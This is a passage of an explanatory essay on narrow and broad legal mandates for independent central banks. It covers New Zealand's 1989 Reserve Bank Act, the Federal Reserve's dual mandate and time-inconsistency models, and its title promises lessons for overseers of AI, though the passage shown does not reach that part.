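# Narrow and Broad Legal Mandates for Independent Central Banks, and What They Suggest for Overseers of AI

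## What an independent central bank does and what its mandate is for

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate on which most other interest rates depend. The Federal Reserve does this in the United States, the Bank of England in the United Kingdom, and the European Central Bank (ECB) in the countries that share the euro. In most rich countries the central bank is also independent, meaning that ministers cannot order it to change the rate, and the officials who vote on the rate serve fixed terms and are not elected. At least 78 national constitutions mention the central bank's status, according to *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster, 2025), a survey for constitutional theorists.

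Legislators decide what an independent central bank should use the interest rate for. They set this out, more or less precisely, in a mandate, which is the set of objectives that the law gives the bank. A narrow mandate has one objective, usually price stability, which in practice means low and steady inflation (the yearly rise in consumer prices). A broad mandate has several. The law may rank them equally, as the Federal Reserve's dual mandate does with price stability and high employment, or it may make one primary, so that the bank pursues the others only as far as they do not harm it. Legislators have argued over these designs for more than thirty years, and some would add financial stability or climate to the list. Anyone who sets up an independent body with power to test or delay the most advanced AI systems will have to write a mandate for it too, and central banks offer a long record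 of how different mandates work out.

### From the interest rate to prices and jobs

Commercial banks keep money on account at the central bank. The Bank of England pays them interest on it at a rate called Bank Rate, and charges them the same rate on loans. When Bank Rate goes up, commercial banks usually charge their own customers more for loans and pay them more on savings. The Bank of England's *Why have interest rates gone up in the UK?* (2026) explains how this reduces spending. A household with a bigger mortgage payment has less left for other things, savers gain more by not spending, and a firm may put off borrowing to invest. Businesses whose customers spend less find it harder to raise prices. Higher rates also tend to lift the pound, which makes imports cheaper, according to the Bank's *How do higher interest rates help to lower inflation?* (2023).

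The fall in spending that slows prices also puts people out of work, because firms that sell less need fewer workers. The harder the bank pushes, the more jobs are lost. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets Bank Rate, described an extreme case in a Bank of England speech in March 2026. He imagined a rate-setter who knew in 2020 everything that was about to happen to the British economy and cared only about inflation. In the simulation, Bank Rate climbs above 10 percent in 2023, against a real peak of 5.25 percent. Inflation still peaks at over 7 percent and returns to target not much sooner than it did in reality. The economy goes through a recession as deep as the one after the 2008 financial crisis, but longer, with millions out of work. Taylor, who has generally wanted lower rates than his colleagues, concludes that the Bank was right to go slowly, though he grants that some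 people would have preferred a path between the simulated one and the real one.

A rate change takes 12 to 18 months to have its full effect according to Taylor, and up to two years according to the Bank's 2023 guide. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) collected 67 published studies and found that prices reach their lowest point an average of 29 months after a rise in rates, with 25 to 50 months typical of developed economies. They also found the effect to be modest, with a rise of one percentage point lowering prices by 0.9 percent at most, on average. The estimates of the delay differ partly because they measure different things, but none implies that the full effect arrives in less than a year in a rich economy.

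Rate-setters have to act on forecasts. In early November 2026 Bank Rate stood at 4 percent, up from 3.75 percent at the end of 2025. UK inflation was 3.5 percent in September, and the Bank of England expected it to reach about 5 percent by mid-2027 because war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. The Bank raised its rate to prevent a further round of inflation, in which firms pass on their fuel bills and workers ask for higher wages to cover theirs, since British interest rates can't lower the world price of gas.

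The timing also matters politically, because borrowers feel a rate rise almost at once, while lower inflation arrives a year or two later, possibly after an election.

### Why governments gave up control

Until the 1980s and 1990s, most governments set the interest rate themselves or kept close control over it. The inflation of the 1970s changed their minds. In Taylor's account, it began with a jump in energy prices that no central bank could have prevented. Governments and central banks then let it spread through wages and prices for years, until only drastic and painful measures would bring it down. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, which had been the main outside constraint on national monetary policy, had collapsed shortly before energy prices jumped.

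Governments first tried to discipline themselves by announcing targets for money supply growth and medium-term plans for reducing inflation. *Central Bank Independence*, a paper from the London School of Economics, describes the results as mixed. Inflation fell where tough people were in charge, but the approach offered little help to countries without them. The paper's examples of success are the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank), Paul Volcker at the Federal Reserve, and the British chancellors Geoffrey Howe and Nigel Lawson.

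Economists had meanwhile found a reason to think that weak ministers were not the whole problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that even a well-informed government acting in the public's interest would produce too much inflation if it did what was best at each moment. One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are built, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

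Inflation has the same structure if one accepts a particular view of the labour market, which Kydland and Prescott wrote as

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

where λ is a positive number and the natural rate is the unemployment that remains when inflation surprises nobody. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, on a guess about prices. If prices then rise faster than they guessed, labour is cheap and firms hire. Only surprise inflation creates jobs, in other words.

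Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the argument into arithmetic. Their policymaker tries to keep this cost as low as possible:

cost = (a/2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here *a* measures how much inflation hurts and *b* how much society gains from each point of surprise inflation. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 4.

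1. The government promises zero inflation, and people believe it and sign wage contracts on that basis. If the government keeps its word, the cost is 0.
2. Once the contracts are in place, the government does better by breaking its word. Its cheapest choice is *b*/*a*, or 4 percent inflation, which takes the cost down to −8, a net gain.
3. Workers and employers can do the same sum. They stop believing the promise and expect 4 percent from the start.
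4. Inflation of 4 percent now surprises nobody and creates no jobs. But zero would be worse, because with wages that assume 4 percent it would mean a slump and a cost of 16. So the government chooses 4 percent, at a cost of 8.

The economy ends up with 4 percent inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with zero inflation. A government that could commit to zero inflation in advance would do better, which is the argument for a rule.

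A government is also tempted to create surprise inflation because it shrinks the real value of public debt, in addition to raising employment. Barro and Gordon estimated that with American public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, each percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the Treasury.

In their model, a government's wish to keep its good name can partly replace a rule. Suppose that after the government breaks a promise of zero inflation, people expect 4 percent for one period and then trust it again. The government gains 8 now and loses 8 next period. Because a later loss weighs less than a present gain, reputation alone cannot sustain the promise. It can sustain some rate between zero and 4 percent, and the less the policymaker discounts the future, the lower that rate will be. A minister six months from an election presumably discounts the future more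 than an official with an eight-year term.

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) points out that this argument was originally for a fixed rule, which needs only a technical office to apply it, not an independent central bank. Kenneth Rogoff made the case for independence in 1985. No rule can cover every shock, so he proposed giving discretion to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a person resists the temptation in step 2 but also responds too weakly to recessions, so even in Rogoff's model, a central banker who cares only about inflation is not the best choice.

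Robert Hall of Stanford University, commenting on Debelle and Fischer's paper, observed that central banks were by then keeping inflation close to zero, although the theory predicted that they would inflate without end. He said that no explanation he knew of satisfied him. The statistical evidence was also less clear than many people thought. Industrial countries with more independent central banks did have lower inflation, but Debelle and Fischer warned that both might come from a national dislike of inflation, and the pattern disappeared once researchers added poorer countries to the sample. Governments made their central banks more independent anyway. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle recalled years later that independence was "all the rage" in 1994. The time-inconsistency argument is probably better at explaining why a promise of low inflation needs some backing than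 at explaining why inflation fell.

### Who chooses the goal

Debelle and Fischer's most lasting contribution was to distinguish goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank with goal independence decides what monetary policy should aim at, and could hold, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. One with instrument independence chooses how to reach its goals, whoever set them. In 1994, New Zealand's central bank had instrument independence but not goal independence, because a contract with the government set its goal. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

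They wanted central banks to have only instrument independence. They did not think a body shielded from political pressure should decide how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices, because citizens reasonably differ on that choice. This is still the standard view, and Taylor repeated it in his 2026 speech.

The line is hard to draw. Van 't Klooster follows a mandate from the wording of the statute to the central bank's trades in financial markets, and finds that officials make substantive choices at each stage. A law that requires "stable prices" does not specify which price index to use, what yearly rise counts as stable, or how long the bank may take to get there. Many countries fill the gap with an inflation target, a published number or range for the yearly rise in a consumer price index. In some of them, a minister sets the target in a remit, a document that specifies the bank's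 objectives for a period. Where nobody outside the bank sets the target, the bank does, so a vague mandate gives the bank considerable goal independence whether or not legislators intended it.

### One rate and two goals

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave his name to a rule that comes up in nearly every argument about broad mandates: a policymaker needs at least as many instruments as targets. Let *r* be the interest rate and *s* a subsidy for hiring, and suppose that

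inflation = 6 − *r*
unemployment = 1 + *r* − *s*

Without the subsidy, a bank must set *r* at 4 to get 2 percent inflation, and unemployment is then 5 percent. To get 4 percent unemployment, it must set *r* at 3, and inflation is then 3 percent. With the subsidy at 1 and *r* at 4, the bank can get both 2 percent inflation and 4 percent unemployment.

Tinbergen's rule matters only when the goals conflict. If households suddenly stop spending, inflation and employment both fall, and one rate cut helps with both. An energy shock can make the goals conflict. New Zealand faced something like this in November 2026, when Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery* (2026) reported that inflation was above the 2 percent midpoint of the target and unemployment had risen to 5.7 percent. Governor Anna Breman blamed fuel costs and geopolitical tension for the inflation,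 and said the aim was still to bring it back sustainably to 2 percent over the medium term. Under Tinbergen's rule, a central bank can still have a second goal in such a case, but someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, because the interest rate alone cannot fully achieve both.

### Three parts of accountability

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. Debelle and Fischer thought a central bank could be held to account in two ways, by having to justify its behaviour or by being penalised for bad results. Both require a standard to judge it by. It helps to separate the standard, the explanation and the consequence, because a central bank can have any one without the others.

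Britain's central bank is held to a standard of 2 percent inflation, and it explains its performance in open letters to the Chancellor, the finance minister, and in hearings before Parliament. New Zealand in the early 1990s was an example of adding a consequence, since the governor answered to the government for meeting the terms of a contract. Debelle and Fischer compared the Bundesbank, which had a fairly clear standard but did not have to explain itself to the legislature, with the Federal Reserve, which had a vague standard but regularly had to explain itself to Congress. They thought each should become more like the other.

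*The main tendencies in modern central banking*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, notes that tight objectives improve accountability but leave less room to adapt when circumstances change. Central banks are also hard to judge by results because their decisions take a year or two to affect inflation, and a war or poor harvest may affect it in the meantime. A missed target therefore does not by itself prove a bad decision, and a fair judgment must also consider the bank's explanation.

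### The objectives in law today

The OECD's *Central banks' governance and operations* compares twelve central banks and finds price stability, or stable purchasing power, in every mandate. The mandates differ in what else they include. Older descriptions of New Zealand's mandate are the most likely to be out of date. Van 't Klooster describes the bank and the government as agreeing on the target together, but under the New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* (2021), a minister issues it in a remit. The Act originally gave the bank a second economic objective, maximum sustainable employment. Parliament removed it with the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* (2023) so that the bank would focus mainly on low and stable inflation (New Zealand Government, 2023).

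New Zealand's dual mandate may come back. In August, interest.co.nz's *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate* (2026) reported that the opposition Labour Party had promised to restore it. Winston Peters, leader of the New Zealand First party, had spoken in favour a month earlier. Coalition talks were about to begin at the end of November.

The table gives the objectives for monetary policy only. The New Zealand and British laws also set a separate objective for financial stability.

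| | Objectives in current law | The number, and who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Stability in the general level of prices over the medium term (Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021, section 9) | The government, in a remit: 1 to 3 percent, with a focus on 2 |
| United Kingdom | Price stability and, subject to that, support for the government's economic policy, including growth and employment (Bank of England Act 1998, section 11) | The government, in a yearly remit: 2 percent |
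| United States | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, unranked (Federal Reserve Act, section 2A) | The Federal Reserve: 2 percent |
| Euro area | Price stability and, without prejudice to that, support for the EU's general economic policies (Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Article 127) | The ECB: 2 percent over the medium term |

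## A single measurable goal: New Zealand's 1989 law

When Don Brash became governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand in September 1988, a 1964 law gave monetary policy a long list of aims, which he joked in Levy's *Interview with Donald Brash* (1999) had included motherhood. The Bank was supposed to promote economic growth and social welfare, with regard to production, trade, full employment and stable prices.

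The 1964 law also left control of monetary policy with the finance minister. Brash describes how this worked in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (2013). Throughout 1981 the Bank privately warned the minister that inflation was building. Robert Muldoon, who was both finance minister and prime minister, had an election coming and did not want to risk losing it by tightening monetary policy. He won narrowly, inflation rose, and in 1982 he imposed controls on prices, wages, dividends and rents. Labour won the 1984 election, and its finance minister, Roger Douglas, asked officials for a way of "Muldoon-proofing" monetary policy.

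The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 was, to Brash's knowledge, the first law anywhere to give a central bank instrument independence without goal independence. It also cut the bank's aims to one.

The argument for a single goal is based on the limits of interest rates. A central bank can use them to affect jobs and output for a year or two, but by the 1980s most economists had concluded that in the long run it determines only the inflation rate. On this view, legislators who list growth and employment beside stable prices are promising the public things that the bank cannot deliver. New Zealand's own record supported this argument. From 1970 to 1984 its inflation was almost always the highest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and its economy grew more slowly than those of other developed countries. Brash praised the 1989 Act for being "honest and realistic" about what a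 central bank can achieve.

Carl Walsh, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, notes two more arguments for a single goal in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995). A single instrument should have a single target, which is Tinbergen's rule at its strictest, and a promise of low inflation is easier to believe from a bank that has no other goal. Supporters of a single goal can accept that fighting inflation reduces employment for a while, but they think the bank should not have a standing instruction to trade off inflation against employment.

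### What the Act required

Parliament passed the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* in December 1989 with the support of both major parties. Section 8 gave the Bank the primary function of running monetary policy for "achieving and maintaining stability in the general level of prices". Under section 10, the Bank was to have regard to the soundness and efficiency of the financial system as it did so, but this was not a second goal.

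Section 9 turned the phrase into a number. Before appointing or reappointing a governor, the finance minister had to agree written policy targets with that person, publish them in the official gazette and lay them before Parliament. This timing gave the minister an advantage, since a candidate who refused the number would presumably not get the job, and Brash told Levy that the government had the "whip-hand" in choosing the goal. But the number had to be a reasonable reading of "stability", it was public, and some candidate had to accept it. The government could also suspend the objective for up to a year at a time, but only by a published order.

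Once the targets were set, the governor decided how to meet them. Section 11 made the governor personally responsible for ensuring that the Bank's actions were consistent with the targets. No committee voted on monetary policy, and the Bank's board of directors had no part in it. The directors monitored the governor on the minister's behalf. At least every six months, the governor had to publish a signed statement explaining how the Bank planned to reach the targets and why, and reviewing how it had done since the last statement.

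Under older laws, a governor could usually lose the job only for serious personal failings, such as a criminal conviction. Section 49 of the 1989 Act let the minister have the governor removed if the governor's performance in ensuring that the Bank achieved the targets had been "inadequate". A missed target gave the minister grounds to consider dismissal, but dismissal was not automatic.

When Brash saw a draft in early 1989, he was surprised that the agreement would be with him and not with the Bank. The minister explained that nobody could fire the whole Bank, or realistically even the whole board. "But we sure as hell can fire the governor!" he added, as Brash recalls in a footnote. New Zealand was reorganising its government departments on the same principle at the time, moving department heads from permanent posts to fixed-term contracts that specified what they had to deliver.

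### The first agreement

The inflation target predated the Act. In a television interview on 1 April 1988, Douglas said that he was thinking of inflation "around 0, or 0 to 1 percent". He was worried that the public would expect the Bank to relax now that inflation was nearing single figures. By the time Brash took office, the target was 0 to 2 percent. The Bank assumed that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about a point, so it treated a measured rate of 1 percent as stable prices, and it allowed a point either side because monetary policy is imprecise. Douglas's successor, David Caygill, put the Act through Parliament. The deadline was set at 1992 partly because a finance minister liked the phrase "0 to 2 by '92", which Brash and his colleagues then repeated constantly.

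The first agreement under the Act appeared in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990). It defined price stability as annual inflation "in the range of 0 to 2 per cent", measured by the consumer price index, and the Bank was to reach that range by the year ending December 1992. Because this index included house prices and mortgage costs, a rise in interest rates would itself raise measured inflation. The agreement therefore required the Bank to publish a second index that used rents instead, calculated in a way that reputable outsiders could check.

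Most of the page deals with exceptions. Four kinds of event allowed the minister and governor to set a new target.

| Event | Condition for reopening the target |
|---|---|
| Change in GST (the sales tax) or another indirect tax | A direct effect on inflation in 1992 or 1993, usually of at least half a percentage point for taxes other than GST |
| Swing in export or import prices | A significant direct effect on inflation, by the Bank's written estimate |
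| Crisis such as a natural disaster or livestock disease | A significant effect on the price level, by the same procedure |
| Gap between the two price indices | At least half a percentage point |

The agreement applied the same principle to taxes, trade prices and crises. The Bank could accept their direct effect on prices, but not what the agreement called "second round effects". Suppose a rise in the sales tax pushes the price level up by 2 percent. Inflation is higher for a year, and the parties can adjust the target to allow for it. If workers then win higher wages to make up for the tax, and firms raise prices again to cover the cost, the Bank has to resist. Rises in wages or profit margins that didn't fit the targets "will not be accommodated by the Bank", according to the New Zealand Gazette.

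Brash complained to Levy that people who called the system rigid did not understand the exceptions. The exceptions answer the most obvious objection to a single number, that a bank pursuing it would deepen a recession every time oil or food prices jumped. They also gave the Bank some influence over how others judged it, because the Bank itself estimated the size of the effect in most of these cases.

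### Paying for results

Economists soon produced a theory to match. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), Walsh asked how a government should reward a central banker who faces the temptation that Barro and Gordon described, of creating surprise inflation to raise employment. In the simplest case the best contract depends only on the inflation that actually occurs:

pay = fixed salary − *t* × inflation

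where *t* is the amount the banker loses for each point of inflation.

A worked example with shocks shows why this was attractive. Suppose that unemployment is 5 percent when inflation surprises nobody, that the government would like it to be 3, and that each point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point. The yearly cost to society is

cost = ½ × inflation² + ½ × (unemployment − 3)²

As in Barro and Gordon's model, a banker who shares these preferences and has no contract ends up with 2 percent inflation, which everyone expects, and unemployment stays at 5 percent. If *t* is 2, the gain from one more point of inflation and the fine for it are both 2 when inflation is zero, so the banker stays at zero and people expect zero.

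Then the economy suffers an unforeseen shock that would add two points to unemployment. The fine is the same, but unemployment now hurts more, so the banker lets inflation rise a little to limit job losses.

| | Ordinary year | Year of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Banker with no contract | Inflation 2, unemployment 5 | Inflation 3, unemployment 6 |
| Banker who pays a fine of 2 per point | Inflation 0, unemployment 5 | Inflation 1, unemployment 6 |
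| Banker who cares only about inflation | Inflation 0, unemployment 5 | Inflation 0, unemployment 7 |

The fine lowers inflation by two points in both years without reducing employment. The banker who cares only about inflation does as well in an ordinary year but badly in the year of the shock, when the loss to society is 8 instead of 5.

This result is often cited in favour of narrow mandates. It supports judging a central bank on inflation alone, but only if the person who signs the contract still cares about unemployment as much as the public does. Walsh states that a bank which cares only about inflation will not produce the best outcome, and that a bank whose preferences differ from society's needs a more complicated contract. The theory therefore supports a single measure of performance better than it supports a single goal. Walsh also found that central bankers left to choose their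 own measure would choose only inflation, however much the public cared about jobs, which is a reason for someone else to choose the measure.

New Zealand considered linking the governor's pay to inflation and decided against it. Bringing inflation down raises unemployment for a time, so Brash might have collected a six-figure bonus just as unemployment peaked. Many people abroad thought his pay was linked to inflation anyway. A French school once sent him a national exam question whose expected answer was apparently that his salary fell when inflation rose.

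The threat of dismissal served the same purpose less precisely. In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (1995), Walsh treats the Act as a rule for firing the governor when inflation passes a critical level, with allowance for supply shocks and for errors in the price index. He thinks the Act is close to the best dismissal rule. But the government can renegotiate the target, so it has an incentive to set the critical level too high.

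Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank official, asks in *Time to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015) why a minister who is prone to tolerate inflation would ever dismiss a governor for delivering too much of it. Walsh's answer is that a government wants low inflation in advance, even if it later welcomes surprise inflation, and can always find another governor. This is only partly convincing, because the minister decides whether to dismiss the governor after the surprise. But because the target is published, a minister who keeps a failing governor has to do so publicly.

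### Focus and effort

Another argument for narrow mandates concerns how hard officials work. Most officials don't get bonuses, but they work partly to build a reputation that will lead to better jobs. Outsiders judge their talent from results, which also depend on luck. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) finds that officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions.

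A simple case shows how that can happen. Suppose talent and luck affect results equally. An observer who sees one unexpectedly good result will credit half of the surprise to talent, so an extra unit of effort raises the official's reputation by half a unit. If the official has a second task, with its own luck, the observer has two results to judge by and gives each a weight of one third. An extra unit of effort on either task then raises the official's reputation by only a third of a unit, so the official has less reason to make it.

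The problem is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which ones the agency is really pursuing. If a governor has a list of aims like the one in the 1964 law, an observer who sees high inflation cannot tell whether the governor handled prices badly or was trying for full employment. Results, good or bad, therefore affect the governor's reputation less. Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that agencies with several missions get less autonomy, which fits New Zealand, where Parliament narrowed the Bank's goal and freed it from the minister in the same Act.

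The argument probably applies better to large agencies with many staff than to the person who sets interest rates. Governors who get inflation wrong have usually misjudged how the economy would respond, and have rarely been idle. A clearer mission doesn't make that judgment much easier, but it does help others see afterwards which way the governor was trying to go.

### How inflation came down

Consumer prices rose 18.9 percent in the year to June 1987, partly because of a new 10 percent sales tax. When the Bank predicted in 1988 that it would get inflation below 4 percent within two years, a newspaper cartoonist mocked the prediction. Inflation was about 5 percent in 1990, when Brash and Caygill were settling the Bank's first five-year budget. The National Party won that year's election and, with Brash's agreement, moved the deadline for reaching 0 to 2 percent from 1992 to 1993. Inflation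 was below 2 percent by the end of 1991. The San Francisco Fed's *Accountability in Practice* reports that inflation averaged 6.9 percent between 1986 and 1992 and 1.35 percent between 1992 and 1994, when it was less than half the American rate. Inflation stayed within the 0 to 2 percent range until mid-1995, when it went slightly over.

Brash has never given the Act all the credit. In 1996 he told other central bankers, in *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand*, that much of the progress came before 1989, since the government had told the Bank to aim for 0 to 2 percent by early 1988. Other countries with bad records had got down to low inflation without changing their institutions so drastically. His later account adds a good deal of luck and help:

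- Inflation had been falling around the world since the early 1980s, and apart from a brief spike during the Gulf War, oil prices did not jump.
- Paul Volcker had already shown in the United States that tight monetary policy could bring inflation down.
- The New Zealand dollar had floated since 1985, which gave the Bank real control over the supply of cash to commercial banks.
- Budget deficits were shrinking, and the government was covering them by selling bonds at home.
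- The Treasury agreed with the Bank about the goal, as did a slim majority of the opposition's members of Parliament.

The record is better evidence for giving a central bank one clear instruction than for putting that instruction in a statute. Brash thinks the statute also helped, mainly by changing how people outside the Bank behaved. In October 1990 Ken Douglas, who led the Council of Trade Unions, wrote in a newspaper that the Bank's objective was undesirably narrow, but that as long as it stood, unions would have to moderate their wage claims to avoid unemployment. He then campaigned for moderate settlements. A few months earlier, Caygill had introduced an expansionary budget ahead of the election. Investors became alarmed, the Bank tightened, and the country's largest newspaper accused the government of "a fiscal fraud". The National Party promised to lower interest rates by giving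 monetary policy "some mates", such as tighter budgets, rather than by putting pressure on the Bank. In fourteen years as governor, Brash could not remember anyone in a governing party complaining that his policy was too tight.

Economists have tested the claim about behaviour. If the law had persuaded people that inflation would fall, their expectations should have dropped before inflation did. Surveys suggest they did not. Walsh reports that expectations fell only after inflation had, Guy Debelle found no gain in credibility, and a test by the Swedish economist Lars Svensson rejected credibility until mid-1992, when inflation had already been in its target range for more than six months. Michael Hutchison found more favourable evidence when he compared the public's forecasts with the Bank's own. The gap between them narrowed after the Act, but inflation fell faster than either expected,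 which made the public look slower to believe than it was. Both findings could be true if the law convinced people that the Bank was serious but they doubted it would succeed until they saw results.

Lowering inflation put people out of work, and unemployment reached 11 percent before dropping to about 6 percent in the recovery. Brash believes the harm would have been greater under the old law but says he cannot prove it.

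### The case made today

The American economist Tyler Cowen defended the Act soon after it passed. In *The Reserve Bank of New Zealand* (1991), he argued that a central bank with full discretion comes under pressure to inflate, and that the Act and the agreement were useful constraints. A recent defence, *Monetary Policy Without Mates* (Hartwich, Crampton and Wilkinson, 2025), was written for the New Zealand Initiative, a Wellington think tank, just after figures showed that the economy had shrunk by 0.9 percent in three months. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had said that the Bank should have cut rates more aggressively, and a commercial bank's chief economist had called its earlier rises "super aggressive".

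The three economists reply that the Bank did what the government had told it to do. Its instructions were to get inflation to the middle of the target range, and Parliament had already removed the employment goal. Inflation in domestic costs such as rents, insurance and council rates was still 5.4 percent in mid-2024. In May 2025 a new survey found that firms expected inflation of 3.94 percent ten years ahead, which suggested to the economists that cutting interest rates too soon could undo the progress on inflation. Meanwhile the government had cut taxes by about $3.7 billion a year, and the savings to pay for this arrived more slowly, which pushed spending up while the Bank was trying to bring it down. The economists don't estimate how much this affected interest rates, and they accept that the Bank's own mistakes helped cause the post-pandemic inflation.

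When the target is a single published number, a government that dislikes the results can openly change the number or change its budget, but it has a harder time blaming the Bank for hitting the target it was given. Holders of a narrow mandate see this as its best feature. The paper is less persuasive when it compares New Zealand with Australia, where inflation fell by about as much and at much the same speed. Australia's central bank has full employment among its objectives, so the comparison defends New Zealand's Reserve Bank against the charge of overdoing disinflation but gives little support to a narrow mandate over a broad one.

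### One governor

The most damaging objection to the 1989 model concerned the governor's role rather than the goal. Reddell accepts that making one person responsible had a logic at the time. Reformers distinguished between outputs, which an agency controls directly, and outcomes, which it only influences. Some Treasury officials hoped to treat monetary policy as an output, for instance by ordering the Bank to make the supply of central bank money grow at a fixed rate, which would have made it easy to check a single official's performance. But no reliable link between that money and prices emerged, so the Bank had to aim at inflation itself, an outcome that takes a lot of judgement to manage.

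Room for judgement gives the governor power. During the boom of the 2000s, underlying inflation stayed well above the middle of the target range and nobody acted against the governor. Reddell infers that another governor could just as legitimately have kept it equally far below the middle, with very different results for house prices, debt, exports and the path of output. The job had also grown by 2015, when the governor could limit how much banks lent to home buyers and was proposing to treat property investors in Auckland differently from those elsewhere. Parliament had designed the post for a simple institution whose main business was monetary policy, and no other advanced country had copied the design. Reddell thinks that institutions should be able to cope with a bad governor, and that a democracy should not leave choices like these to one unelected person. He does not argue that policy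 had been worse than in other countries.

The Bank's outside directors had addressed a similar concern in 2001, after Svensson, whom the government had asked to review the Bank, recommended giving monetary policy to a committee of senior staff. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *RB Response To The Svensson Report* (2001), the directors called the danger of relying on an individual "overstated". They said the Act and the agreement bound the governor, who was appointed only after a rigorous process, was constantly monitored by the board, and had to explain policy to Parliament, the press and financial markets. The governor also did not decide in isolation, they said. For each policy statement the Bank asked four or more staff to argue for tightening and then for loosening, and senior colleagues gave the governor written advice. The directors thought bringing in outside experts would create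 conflicts of interest.

These safeguards are real, but the first depends on the mandate being narrow. An agreement with a single numerical target limits how a governor sets interest rates, but not the same governor's decisions about mortgage lending or bank supervision, where, as Reddell points out, the goals are vague and results are hard to measure. Each power that Parliament added therefore weakened the case for a sole decision-maker, while the case for a measurable goal in monetary policy stayed much the same. New Zealand eventually separated the two, and by 2025 a Monetary Policy Committee was setting the interest rate with price stability as its single objective.

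## Two equal goals: the Federal Reserve's dual mandate

In 1977, twelve years before New Zealand cut its central bank's goals to one, the US Congress gave the Federal Reserve several. When Congress created the Fed in 1913, its job was to steady the banks and supply currency, and its founders relied on the gold standard to keep prices stable. *Dual mandate, dual headache*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for a single goal and describes how employment became part of the Fed's mandate. The Employment Act of 1946 made maximum employment a national responsibility but did not change the Fed's own law. Congress responded to the combined high inflation and high unemployment of the 1970s with the Federal Reserve Reform Act of 1977, which added employment to the Fed's legal goals.

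Section 2A of the Federal Reserve Act is a single sentence. In it, Congress directs the Fed to keep money and credit growing in line with the economy's long-run capacity to produce, so as to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Congress did not define or rank these goals, or say what the Fed should do when they conflict. The part about money growth has little effect now, because the Fed stopped setting ranges for it in 2000.

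Congress once put numbers on both main goals. The Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, usually called Humphrey-Hawkins, set national goals of 4 percent unemployment and 3 percent inflation by 1983. That year, inflation averaged 3.2 percent and unemployment 9.6 percent. Opponents of an employment goal can take this as a sign that monetary policy controls prices but not jobs over the long run. Supporters can answer that the Fed's campaign against inflation caused much of that unemployment, so monetary policy does affect jobs in the short run.

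### A number for prices and none for jobs

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), on which the Fed's governors and the heads of its regional banks sit, sets American interest rates. Since January 2012 it has published a short statement of how it interprets the law, which it reviews every year. The statement defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which is broader than the better-known consumer price index. Congress did not choose that number. *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, observes that having two goals did not stop the Fed from adopting an inflation target.

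The FOMC has never set a numerical goal for employment because, it says, the maximum "is not directly measurable" and changes over time, largely due to factors monetary policy does not control. *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026), by St. Louis Fed economist Fernando Martin, gives examples of these factors. People retire, go back to school or stop work to run a home, and immigration and technology change the workforce. The official unemployment rate also leaves out people who want a job but have given up looking. The FOMC therefore looks at a range of figures, such as payrolls and the number of vacancies per unemployed person, and Martin calls its conclusion "a judgment call at the end of the day".

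In the current version of its statement, issued in August 2025 and reaffirmed in January 2026, the FOMC defines maximum employment as the highest level that can last "in a context of price stability". Congress did not rank the two goals, but this definition makes maximum employment depend on price stability. If hiring is so strong that it pushes inflation up, employment is by definition above its maximum, and the Fed can raise rates without giving up either goal.

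When inflation is too high and employment too low, the FOMC promises a "balanced approach" that takes account of how far each is from its goal and how long each will probably take to return to it. The FOMC gives no weights, so nobody could work out from this phrase what it would do in a particular year. New Zealand's first agreement, by contrast, listed in advance the events that could reopen the target.

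The FOMC can also change how it interprets its mandate without asking Congress. In 2020, after years of inflation below 2 percent, it adopted flexible average inflation targeting, which meant aiming somewhat above 2 percent for a time to make up the difference. It also said it would respond to shortfalls of employment from the maximum, rather than to deviations in either direction, so strong hiring alone would not be a reason to raise rates. It dropped both changes in 2025. Section 2A stayed the same throughout, which shows how much goal independence, in Debelle and Fischer's sense, an unranked list of goals leaves to the central bank.

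The third goal, moderate long-term interest rates, rarely comes up. The Fed holds that it will meet this goal if it achieves the other two. This is reasonable, because lenders want compensation for the inflation they expect over the life of a loan, so stable prices tend to keep long-term rates down. But the goal is in the statute, so others can invoke it. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans push to revamp Federal Reserve mandate* describes how Stephen Miran, an economic adviser to President Trump, raised it at his 2025 confirmation hearing for the Fed's board. Trump was then demanding much lower interest rates, and Miran also wanted them lower.

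### Why count jobs at all

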